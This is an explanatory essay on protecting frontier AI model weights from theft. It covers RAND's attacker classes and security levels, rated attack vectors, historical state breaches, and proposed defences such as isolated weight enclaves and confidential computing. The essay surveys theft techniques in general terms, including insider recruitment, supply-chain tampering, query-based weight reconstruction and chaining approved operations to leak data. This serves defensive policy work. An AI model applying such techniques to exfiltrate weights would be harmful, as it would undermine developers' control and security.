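# Can frontier AI models be protected from theft, and does partial security help?

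## What a model thief would take, and how security is graded

AI model weight security is the part of computer security that aims to stop people from copying trained AI models without permission. It matters most for frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Their developers mostly keep them on servers in data centres and sell access, so customers can send questions over the internet and get answers without ever holding the model. An intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee might still steal it. Specialists disagree about whether a company can stop the most capable states from doing so, and about how much its security helps if it can't.

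### What is in the file

A language model has two parts. The architecture fixes the sequence of arithmetic that turns an input text into a prediction of what comes next, and the weights are the numbers used in that arithmetic. The weights start out more or less random. Training runs enormous quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight to make the predictions slightly better. After training, the weights contain what the model has learned. They are stored as an ordinary but large file. Outside estimates put the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, in the terabytes. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice.

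A stolen model is valuable because the thief avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, compares that cost with the cost of running a finished model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These 2024 figures leave out most of the spending on staff and infrastructure, and training costs were already rising fast.

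The thief also escapes the developer's control. Developers monitor what customers ask for and train their models to refuse some requests, but they can't monitor a thief who runs the model on private machines. The model's tendency to refuse is encoded in its weights, so the thief can remove it by fine-tuning, a further and much cheaper round of training on examples the thief chooses.

Someone who has the weights still needs chips to run them on, code that implements the right architecture, and staff who know enough machine learning to combine them. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might work it out from the structure of the file. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, called these needs "fairly small potatoes" in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). That seems right for a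 small group that wants help with one attack. It is less obviously right for a government that wants a stolen model to do the work of a large research staff, because that would take a great many chips, and the price of half a cent per thousand tokens applies only to someone who already has them.

Weight theft is easy to confuse with other ways a developer can lose its lead. One is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A rival can use it to copy some of a model's abilities through the same access that customers have, without touching the weights. Another is the theft of algorithmic insights, or know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can reveal a valuable technique in a conversation, and that the technique helps a rival build new models, whereas stolen weights supply one finished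 model. Some developers also publish their weights, which makes guarding any particular copy pointless. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of these open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of how well a developer protects its weights uses a scale from the 2024 RAND study. Nevo's team interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and experts on insider threats. An insider is an employee or contractor who steals, or who is bribed, coerced or deceived into helping a thief. The team sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, then defined a security level for each class, SL1 to SL5.

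RAND's definitions of SL1 to SL4 begin "a system that can likely thwart", but its definition of SL5 opens with the weaker "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The last column below quotes the rest of each definition.

| Class and level | Who attacks | Time | Budget, up to | What the level should thwart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1, SL1 | One person with some limited security expertise and no foothold | Days | $1,000 | "amateur attempts" |
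| OC2, SL2 | One broadly capable person with their own hacking tools | Weeks | $10,000 | "most professional opportunistic efforts by attackers that execute moderate-effort or nontargeted attacks" |
| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Months | $1 million | "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4, SL4 | A hundred people, including spies and burglars as well as hackers, with a state behind them | A year | $10 million | "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
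| OC5, SL5 | A thousand people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, and access that a state has built up over decades | Years | $1 billion | "most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" |

The same intelligence service can mount either an OC4 or an OC5 operation, depending on how badly it wants the target. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. So "secure against China" or "secure against the United States" has no definite meaning unless we know how high a priority the model is for that state. Even SL5 covers only "most" top-priority operations, so no level on the scale guarantees security.

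RAND next listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. It included a technique if it found a documented real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for uses that had never become public. The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each technique. Scores run in steps of 20 percentage points, from 1 for a chance of up to 20 per cent to 5 for a chance of more than 80 per cent. The table has one example from each of RAND's nine categories.

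| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a software flaw that the vendor does not know about (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Planting a deliberate backdoor in it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
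| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a second, less protected copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Reconstructing weights by querying the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Getting past locks, badges and guards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with code that the company builds on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
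| Human intelligence (5) | Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Across the full list, OC5 scores a 5 on 20 of the 38 vectors, OC4 on nine and OC3 on two. Nine vectors score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for a state (RAND counts eight in its text, but its scores give nine). A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against those vectors.

Each of these scores is the chance that a single step succeeds, not the chance of losing a model. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, plus any specific obstacle, such as a hardened device, that the technique exists to defeat. If a theft took four independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, it would succeed about 41 per cent of the time. The chance would be lower against a better-defended company, and higher if attackers tried again, picked the weakest route, or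 had methods that nobody interviewed had heard of. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, so there is no good record to check the scores against.

The scores rest on expert judgement. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the techniques, and the team summarized their numbers, ranges and remarks as a rounded "center of mass", overruling an expert only where known cases contradicted the claim. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers, but much less about OC4 and OC5, and about physical break-ins, supply chains and human spies. These parts of the table matter most for deciding whether a state can be kept out.

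Each security level has a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND's experts considered the minimum for that level, including everything required at lower levels. SL2 is mostly good standard practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 the company treats its own staff as possible thieves, so authorised staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard. SL4 moves the critical protections from software into hardware and requires four independent layers of defence. SL5 requires eight layers and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

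A company could carry out every measure on a level's list and still fall short of that level, because levels are defined by which attackers they stop and the measures are only a best guess at how to do that. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 list would be enough against every attacker, including OC5. Others thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, the benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 look more like informed proposals than tested standards.

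The scale is still in common use. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, uses it to describe the goal of the SL5 Task Force, which she co-leads. The group, about 40 people from across the industry, wants to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted RAND's attacker classes and levels without substantive changes and used them to build a parallel scale for algorithmic insights.

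### What "feasible" has to specify

RAND's statement that SL5 was out of reach is compatible with its more optimistic report on heavily protected facilities for running AI models. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that operators could build such facilities today with proven technology. The facilities require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends them for uses like national security and emergency response. A company that serves the public and constantly updates its models would find it harder to work within those restrictions. Whether protection is "feasible" depends on four things, and people who argue about it often leave at least one of them unstated.

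How secure a system is depends partly on who is attacking it. Getting an agent hired scores 1 for a crime syndicate and 5 for a state's top-priority operation, so the same hiring process can be adequate against the syndicate but hopeless against the state.

How long the protection has to last also matters, because a thief can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, a thief who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of getting in at least once. The time needed depends on what the defender fears. Nevo conceded to Rodriguez that when the worry is competition between countries, newer models erode the value of a stolen one, though he thought a theft could still give years of advantage. He was more concerned about a model that could help someone do something terrible, which stays just as dangerous after its successor comes out.

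The most capable attacker RAND considers can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. Even that figure understates the problem, because a state that already has the tools and agents pays much less for one more theft than a newcomer would. Defenders face significantly higher cost and effort at each security level, and some SL5 measures may take years to put in place.

Of the drawbacks of tighter security, RAND's experts argued most about slower research and damage to collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Nevo argues for reducing the number by calculating that if 50 employees can read the weights, and each has a 98 per cent chance of not leaking them, the chance that none of them does is about 36 per cent. But researchers need to work with the model, and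 every restriction slows somebody down. At SL5, staff could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. Thiergart expects that the strict compartments of American classified programmes, where people know only what their own task requires, would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. A developer that accepts such a slowdown alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't, so the slowdown can rule out a measure that the company could easily afford.

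With those four things specified, the question of whether frontier models can be protected from theft becomes whether a developer can keep its weights from an OC5 operation for as long as the model is dangerous or gives an advantage. The developer or its government must be willing to pay for the security, and the security must not slow research so much that the developer gives up on it or falls behind.

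Even if the answer to the question above is no, partial security might still help. Partial security stops some attackers, and may delay or expose others or make theft harder for them, but it doesn't stop them all. A company might stop criminals and insiders but no state. Or it might stop a state's routine operations but not its top-priority one, or only delay that one by two years. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that raising the cost of acquiring a dangerous capability changes the decision for actors who were barely willing to pursue it, and that such controls can delay the spread of a capability even where they may not contain it permanently. How much this helps depends on how many would-be thieves are barely willing, and on what anyone does with the extra time.

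## The case that a determined state cannot be kept out

Pessimists about weight security mostly accept that a company can make itself too hard a target for criminals, but they doubt it can hold out against the few states able to mount an OC5 operation. "State-proof" security might mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to get the weights within two years. Pessimists say nobody can promise those odds while the weights are in use. They also expect companies to refuse the measures that would come closest to working, because of their cost.

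### Why the thief has the advantage

A thief needs only one successful attempt to get the model, so the company has to stop every attempt. If a state makes ten independent attempts in two years, the company must hold each one's chance of success to about 1 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all. The company also has to protect every route to the model. RAND points out that a company with otherwise comprehensive security can still lose its weights through a second, less protected copy.

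Attackers have many ways into an AI company through software and equipment that outsiders made. Jeffrey Ladish's *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) lists staff laptops, email and chat, the machines that collect training data, the code repository and the servers that answer customers as possible ways in. Ladish used to work on security at the AI developer Anthropic and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. Each of these systems depends on other software that outsiders wrote. RAND cites an industry report that found at least one known high-risk flaw in 48 per cent of open-source codebases. Some flaws are deliberate. In 2024, a maintainer of a widely used open-source compression library was found to have planted a backdoor in it, aimed at the remote-login software on Linux computers. Attackers can also get in through ordinary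 equipment. The thieves who took financial data on 110 million customers of the American retailer Target entered its network through the heating and air-conditioning system.

No company can inspect all the software and hardware it uses. RAND's SL5 benchmark would restrict a developer to software and hardware that it makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. Pessimists doubt that any AI company would agree to that.

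A state can also recruit a company's staff, and its spy service can make an employee more likely to help than the company expects. According to RAND, recruiters can hide which state they work for and what they want, so they can choose a story that suits the person. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to be slowing it down. A state can also threaten an employee's family, or get the company to hire an agent it trained years earlier for technical jobs in general. The recruit may not need permission to read the weights. A $180 USB cable can give an outsider remote control of the computer it plugs into, so the recruit may only need to get near the right desk.

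An AI company can't lock its model's weights away, because the servers that answer paying customers need both the weights and a connection to the outside world. RAND wrote in 2024 that standard industry practice and off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated while a machine works on it, would help, but it was not ready for production at the time. Networks with no outside connection also leak. One expert told RAND that unintended communication with the outside happened about 300 times a year on classified networks of this kind. A spy can also break an important service and wait for staff to plug in an outside device to repair it.

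A thief who needs only one success must still get through every layer of defence. If each of SL5's eight layers independently stops half of the attempts that reach it, only one attempt in 256 gets through, well under the 1 per cent the company needs. But the layers are not independent if the same supplier's software runs in all of them, or if one administrator can switch them all off. Pessimists expect to find some such shared weakness in any real company. Ladish notes, however, that each use of a zero-day may expose it, and then the vendor fixes the flaw and the state has to spend millions of dollars on a new one.

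Some pessimists claim only that the most capable states will get a developer's source code. This weaker claim is easier to believe, since source code is small and many employees need it, but the developer might still be able to protect the much larger weights. Optimists reply that nobody has yet made an extraordinary effort to defend a model against a state, so nobody knows whether it would work. This seems fair, but it also means that SL5 is untested and a developer would be relying on it to protect a dangerous model.

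### Breaches of guarded targets

Pessimists cite a long record of states breaking into places that had strong reasons to keep them out. Some of these cases are much stronger evidence than others.

One of the most cited cases, the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), is weaker evidence than it looks. OPM held security clearance forms, which ask about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts. Hackers based in China got in with a credential stolen from a subcontractor. They took 5.6 million fingerprints and files on 21.5 million people, according to Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership*. Ladish adds that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept its records elsewhere, so Chinese officials could look for supposed diplomats who were missing from the OPM files, and that the United States had to withdraw agents from several countries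 as a result. The stolen forms would also help a spy service find people to bribe or blackmail for a later theft.

But OPM was not well defended. After a year-long investigation, the House Oversight Committee's staff concluded in *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) that basic controls and quicker use of modern security tools could have significantly delayed the theft and might have prevented it, according to a passage quoted in FedSmith's *New Report Details the Extent of Damage Done by OPM Data Breaches* (2016). The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, rejected the findings and said the report had factual deficiencies and left out contractors' mistakes, according to *U.S. personnel management hack preventable, congressional probe finds* (2016). Since the two sides disagreed largely about whose mistakes mattered, the case offers little evidence about how a defender who makes few mistakes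 would fare.

Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium, was a much harder target. Its control systems had no internet connection, yet the Stuxnet malware reached them and damaged the centrifuges. RAND cites a press report that the attackers compromised five suppliers and set up several front companies to get a single mechanic into the site with a USB device. If the report is accurate, it shows how much effort a state will put into one target. RAND also cites a survey of 17 families of malware that used USB devices to cross into isolated networks over 15 years, all with suspected links to states. So disconnecting a network from the internet is not enough to keep a state out. But Natanz is better evidence that a state can reach isolated weights than that it can steal them, because the sabotage only required getting a small program in, while theft would require getting terabytes out.

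The F-35 fighter aircraft is a closer parallel because the attackers wanted to copy something. Ladish says the United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone, and that China stole many of the designs and used them in a similar aircraft of its own. The hackers first broke into the less secure of the many companies working on the project, then moved from those to others. An AI developer also depends on outside firms, including cloud providers and equipment suppliers. The aircraft's builders had to share designs with the firms that made the parts, but an AI developer can keep the weights in a few places and give most suppliers no access to them. However, the developer has more to lose from a single theft, because anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model, whereas China still had to build an aircraft from the stolen designs.

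In the SolarWinds attack, hackers tampered with a product that many organisations used to manage their networks. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel and Cisco among the companies affected, along with the Pentagon and the US agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. Some of the victims were therefore specialists in defence, and AI companies also buy essential products from others. The attack is good evidence that a state can get into many strong organisations at once through a trusted supplier. It doesn't show that the attackers reached the best-protected data in each, because "affected" can mean anything from installing the tampered update to suffering a serious theft.

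Governments with strict vetting have also employed spies for years without noticing. Ana Montes worked for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade, after Cuba recruited her for her views on American policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) claimed he spied purely for money. If those agencies missed spies for years, an AI company with less power to investigate its staff will probably miss some too. But most employees who might help a thief don't need to be able to copy the whole weights file for their jobs. A company that lets staff use the weights only through restrictive software can limit what a spy could take alone, although the spy might still hand over passwords or plug in a device.

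We know about all these cases because the thieves succeeded, so they don't show how often such thefts fail. A state that tried and failed to steal a secret has no reason to announce it, and the target may never have noticed. The list of famous breaches would look the same whether states had succeeded in five of six attempts or five of five hundred. The list also omits thefts that nobody detected, which makes states look less successful than they are. Ladish argues that most state attacks go undetected, because most entries on the National Security Agency's leaked target lists never appeared in public reports of breaches. But those lists record targets rather than successes, and some of the operations presumably failed. RAND cites a press report that US agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, but this figure doesn't come with a success rate.

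Pessimists who deny that a company can be 80 per cent confident of preventing theft for two years only have to believe that the chance of theft in that time is above 20 per cent. That is plausible for any developer that has not taken exceptional security measures, because isolation, vetting and enormous budgets have each failed against a state at least once. The record can't show that a determined state always gets in, but the pessimists' claim doesn't depend on that.

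### Who would pay to keep a state out

The economic half of the argument is that developers will not take exceptional security measures, even if they would work. Ladish guesses that reaching SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He also cites RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research could take as long as five years. If two companies had equal budgets and only one paid for SL5, the other would have 50% more to spend on everything else. Ladish stresses that his estimate is uncertain, and a third may be far too high for a company that now spends tens of billions of dollars on chips, but SL5 would still be expensive and customers can't see the added security.

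The slowdown from tight security may hurt a company more than the expense. If a company has a six-month lead and security slows its research by a quarter, a rival that keeps working at the company's old speed will catch up in two years. A three-month lead would last one year. A theft could wipe out much of the lead at once, so accepting the slowdown might be sensible if the company expected the security to work. Pessimists think it would slow down and probably lose the weights anyway.

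A company pays for its own security, while much of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people. Ladish calls this a "tragedy of the commons". He thinks ordinary commercial incentives might get companies to SL3 and a few to SL4, but not to SL5. Pessimists with experience of high-assurance security describe specialists telling management that only one measure will give the protection it has asked for. In their account, management refuses that measure, adopts a weaker one and then treats the two as equivalent.

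A government could pay for the security or require it of every developer in the country. Either policy would remove a developer's disadvantage relative to domestic competitors, but not foreign ones.

Ladish doesn't share the pessimists' conclusion. He calls weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because engineers can mostly apply existing methods. He argues that companies won't keep a state out on their own, not that it's impossible. This distinction matters for policy because governments can change incentives, but it makes no difference to a company that has to decide this year whether to train a model it can't yet protect.

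### What pessimists would do instead

80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which the interviewer Rob Wiblin played devil's advocate with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Wiblin suggested that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. He raised two possible conclusions, that developers should not train models that would be dangerous if stolen and that they should do the work inside government.

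Karnofsky replied that refusing to train makes no sense "unless we get everyone in the world to agree with that forever". This is a good argument against one careful company abstaining while the others carry on. It is weaker against an agreement among the leading developers to wait until their security is good enough, because that agreement wouldn't have to last forever. The developers would need some way to check that everyone was keeping to it.

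On moving training into the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, Karnofsky argued that if the NSA can be secure, a company probably can too, with a lot of effort. The company would have to find out what the NSA does differently and copy it. That would take many skilled security people, but he wanted companies to have them anyway. But a company can't copy everything. Ladish points out that hiring laws limit how far employers can screen applicants, and that a data centre ultimately needs armed guards. He also thinks governments have the best attackers. A company can hire testers to break into its systems, but they can't legally plant spies or threaten staff as a foreign state would, so only a government can give it a realistic test.

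Ladish lists several weaknesses of government control. Hackers have broken into both the NSA and the FBI. Technology companies employ most of the best defensive engineers and can pay them more than the government can, and bureaucracy makes difficult technical work harder. He ends up favouring some kind of partnership. The pessimists' argument about suppliers, insiders and files in use also applies to government, so they can't consistently put much hope in the NSA.

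Karnofsky also rejected the billion-dollar point. He said that a state can make mistakes in any really difficult operation, fail several times and lose months, and that it may take a greater risk of getting caught. His argument shows that a possible theft can still be slow and risky, but not that the company will keep its weights.

Others would rely on deterrence between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear deterrence. A state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. To prevent both outcomes, rivals have reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly degrade the training or, at the extreme, physically attack the data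 centres. If every government expects this, none should try to race ahead.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) calls SL5 a "remarkably daunting task". He thinks it is arguably much less important than SL3 or SL4, which would protect models from insiders and non-state attackers, because powerful states can deter each other but can't reliably deter terrorists. He also opposes a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project, because rivals could easily find its data centres, many of the researchers have family in rival countries, and others would fail to get a security clearance. He adds that securing it against a superpower would take time and money that the United States needs for the competition itself.

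MAIM, the threat to sabotage anyone who races to superintelligence, was not designed to prevent theft and does not stop a state from quietly copying a rival's model. To deter theft, the victim would have to extend the threat to anyone who runs stolen weights, and would first have to discover the theft. Karnofsky makes a similar suggestion, that an international system monitoring AI development could also look for stolen models and punish the thieves. MAIM may even discourage strong security, because secret sabotage requires access to a rival's data centre, and a government that depends on such access has less reason to want everyone's data centres secured.

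Readers who commented on Hendrycks's article doubted that the threat of sabotage would be reliable enough to work as a deterrent. A country that launches a nuclear attack can be nearly certain of retaliation, but a country that builds superintelligence might have cyberdefences good enough to stop the sabotage, or might put its data centre deep underground. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when a project had become dangerous. One commenter argued that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of large data centres to disable. But Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that states might also strike the computing and energy infrastructure that training depends on, as Delaney explains in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Such strikes would be harder to recover from, but would carry a much greater risk of war.

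A treaty would avoid some of that danger, and spying on a rival's laboratories might help enforce it by showing whether the rival was keeping its promises. A government might also feel less pressure to cut corners on safety if it saw that its rival was far behind. But a spy who can read a laboratory's progress reports may also be close to getting its model weights.

Pessimists who don't expect a treaty would rather assume that a hostile state will eventually have the model, and work on limiting the damage. But they doubt that developers will do this, because a company that planned seriously for the loss of its weights would have to admit that its security would probably fail, while telling its customers and its government that the model was safe to build.

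## The case that weights can be protected even if ideas cannot

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agrees with pessimists about most of the difficulties. He accepts that a thief only has to succeed once and that no company would accept security measures that slowed its research by half, and he gives up on protecting most research ideas. But he thinks developers could protect the weights of a few especially important models from even the most capable states, if companies and governments worked on the problem together.

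### Brundage's argument

His argument begins with the size of the file. A model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes, and he expects frontier models to be larger. Writing down a trillion weights at one per second would take about 32,000 years. Computers copy files far faster, but engineers can limit the speed of the cables that leave a data centre. Thiergart points out that a valuable research idea, by contrast, may be only a couple of lines of code, which a researcher can remember and take to a rival. RAND draws the same contrast in its study of algorithmic insights. A developer can gather its weights in one place and guard them, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

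Brundage adds that almost nobody needs direct access to the file. Customers already work through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers, and some can fine-tune a model that way. He says a developer's own researchers can do almost all their work through an API too. That seems right for the researchers themselves, but some of their programs do need direct access. Code that trains a model further or examines how it works internally has to read or change the weights, and a malicious program with that access could copy them. So a company also has to control which code can access the file.

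If people don't need the weights themselves, the company can send everything they do need through a few narrow channels. Brundage imagines a data centre that lets through only certain kinds of queries and answers, up to a daily limit, with careful review of anything outside those rules. He concedes that developers have sometimes designed their APIs so badly that outsiders could steal parts of a model, but calls this a solvable technical problem. He also says he has yet to see an argument that the scheme is impossible. That is a fair reply to people who say it can't be done, but it leaves open whether anyone will build it in time.

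The last premise is that no company has to pay for all of this alone. One company can publish a technique that others adopt, and governments can fund research that no single company would fund. Security tools also sometimes become more convenient. Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services, made companies safer and saved employees time. Brundage would spend first on confidential computing and on free, well-documented software that gives staff limited access to a model.

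Sharing designs is a good way to reduce the work and expense of inventing security measures. It does less to reduce the delays those measures cause, because researchers still spend hours waiting for approvals. Brundage himself expects some of the slowdown to remain whatever anyone invents, and says we won't know how much until companies try.

He would count the effort as a success if stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. This is an easier standard than stopping every state, but it gets harder to meet as models get more expensive. Spending $1 billion to steal a model makes no sense if the model costs $100 million to train, but it saves a state $4 billion if the model costs $5 billion.

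Rivals can also catch up by distilling a model or by finding the same ideas themselves, so protecting the weights may not protect a developer's lead. Brundage replies that some models will still be worth protecting, such as those that cost billions of dollars or were trained on very sensitive data. He wants the technology to exist for those cases, even if most models never need it.

### Two secrets that have mostly stayed safe

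Brundage offers two precedents. The first is the private keys of certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. An authority signs certificates with a secret number, its private key, and a thief with a top-level key could impersonate almost any site. Brundage says that such keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and that their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them.

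Owners of private keys protect them with hardware security modules, devices that sign things on request but never reveal the key. A similar device for weights would give out answers without revealing the model. As with private keys, only a small number of people need access to the weights. The AI developer also has an advantage in file size, since weights are much larger than a private key, which fits on a sheet of paper.

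But a top-level key can stay offline in a vault most of the time, because it only signs certificates for the lower-level keys that do the daily work. Nothing can stand in for a frontier model's weights in this way, so they have to be in the memory of a great many chips while the model serves its users. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that decades of cryptographic research went into proving hardware security modules safe, and that no equivalent body of work exists for running AI models. Unlike a signature, which reveals practically nothing about the key, a model's answers always reveal something about the model.

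Nuclear weapons are the other precedent. Many people would like to steal one, but no terrorist has ever destroyed a city with one. Governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on controls while keeping the weapons ready to use, so Brundage concludes that a thing can be both secure and usable. He acknowledges some close calls, including one at the end of the Cold War, when the United States and Russia worked together to secure weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. Countries with better controls still help others guard their stockpiles, because almost nobody gains from an unsecured bomb. This cooperation is a good example for companies that want to share security methods, but a government that wants its rival's AI model has no such reason to help guard it.

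A bomb's owner can discover a theft by counting the stock, and the thief gets only one bomb. When weights are stolen, the originals stay in place and the thief can copy them as often as he likes. In that respect weights are more like the design of a bomb, and Soviet spies did steal the American design in the 1940s. Weights are also harder to isolate than a stored warhead, because the model has to answer questions from millions of strangers.

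Brundage chose both examples because their security held, just as pessimists choose breaches, and he doesn't say how many serious attempts it defeated. The examples refute the idea that nobody can keep a very valuable secret for decades, but they are much weaker evidence about a secret that thousands of chips have to read all day.

### Isolation, approval and narrow interfaces

The SL5 Task Force has tried to turn this kind of optimism into a specification. In March it published a first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), after workshops with engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft consists of additions to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers only the measures that a developer must start on years ahead, such as those involving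 buildings and chips.

The authors mainly consider a developer that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that such a developer would earn more by using a model internally than by selling access to it. Protecting the model would then be much easier because the protected network would have no public users, but the design doesn't show how to protect a model in daily public use. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models for users at SL5. A company could sell a weaker model and keep its best one for internal use, but it would give up the revenue from its best product.

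The draft proposes two layers of isolation for the weights. The whole research network would have no outside connection, and the most sensitive models would be kept within it in "weight enclaves", smaller networks that run as little software as possible and have a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Isolation would block a hacker who gets into a laptop or an email account and works inwards from there. Governments have run isolated networks for decades. Stuxnet shows that a state can still get into one, but the limit on outgoing data would make it much harder to get a file as large as the weights out.

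It is less clear that a developer could train a frontier model this way. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other over a network. Anything too big for the data limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. The authors admit that training one model across several sites may prove infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is that the sites work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media. For a company that relies on several data centres for its largest training runs, the ban on network connections could be the most expensive rule in the draft. The authors ask for evidence that long-distance links can be made secure enough, and say they might relax the rule if someone provides it.

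The draft requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on the weights, such as moving them, and at least one must belong to a small group of custodians. The company could split a cryptographic key between the two so that neither can act without the other. This stops a single bribed employee or a hacker with one stolen password. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, the chance of a leak would be about 64 per cent if it took one willing person and 26 per cent if it took two. With only ten custodians, it would fall below 2 per cent. These figures assume that the employees act independently, but a spy service that has recruited one custodian will look for another. The technique is old and companies can use it today. It would take up little of researchers' time as long as they seldom need to move the file.

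Researchers would lose more time to the limits on code. Only tested and cryptographically signed programs could run inside an enclave, and the draft bans interactive coding there. A researcher used to changing a line and rerunning an experiment would have to submit the change and wait. These limits would stop an insider from writing a quick script to copy the weights, and would stop most malware. To limit the damage to research, the draft lets unreviewed code run in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network, without direct access to the weights. This seems a good compromise for experiments that only need a model's answers, but it does little for people who retrain the model or examine its internals.

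Code signing is a mature technique, but it only shows that someone approved a program. An attacker may be able to leak data by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They describe two promising approaches. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, or the developer could merge operations into larger units and verify those. They don't know whether either would work for ordinary training and research.

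### Confidential computing and the secure weight module

Encryption usually protects a file while it is stored or sent across a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and whoever controls the machine then may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that.

The manufacturer puts a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts up, it checks its own basic software and signs a report of what it is running, a step called attestation. The developer's systems check the report and only then release the key that decrypts the weights. The chip decrypts them inside a protected area that the machine's operating system can't read, and encrypts whatever it sends to other chips. If all of this works, neither a hacker who takes over the operating system nor a dishonest administrator at a cloud company can read the weights.

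Confidential computing has advanced since RAND judged it unready for production in 2024. Brundage wrote in 2025 that the available features could not handle full-size models and had not been tested enough against serious attackers. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues reported that the major cloud providers and chip makers sell some form of it. They also describe projects by Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it when running models for customers. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to their agenda, where confidential computing ranks fourth in importance among the priorities. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could gain business from several of the recommendations.

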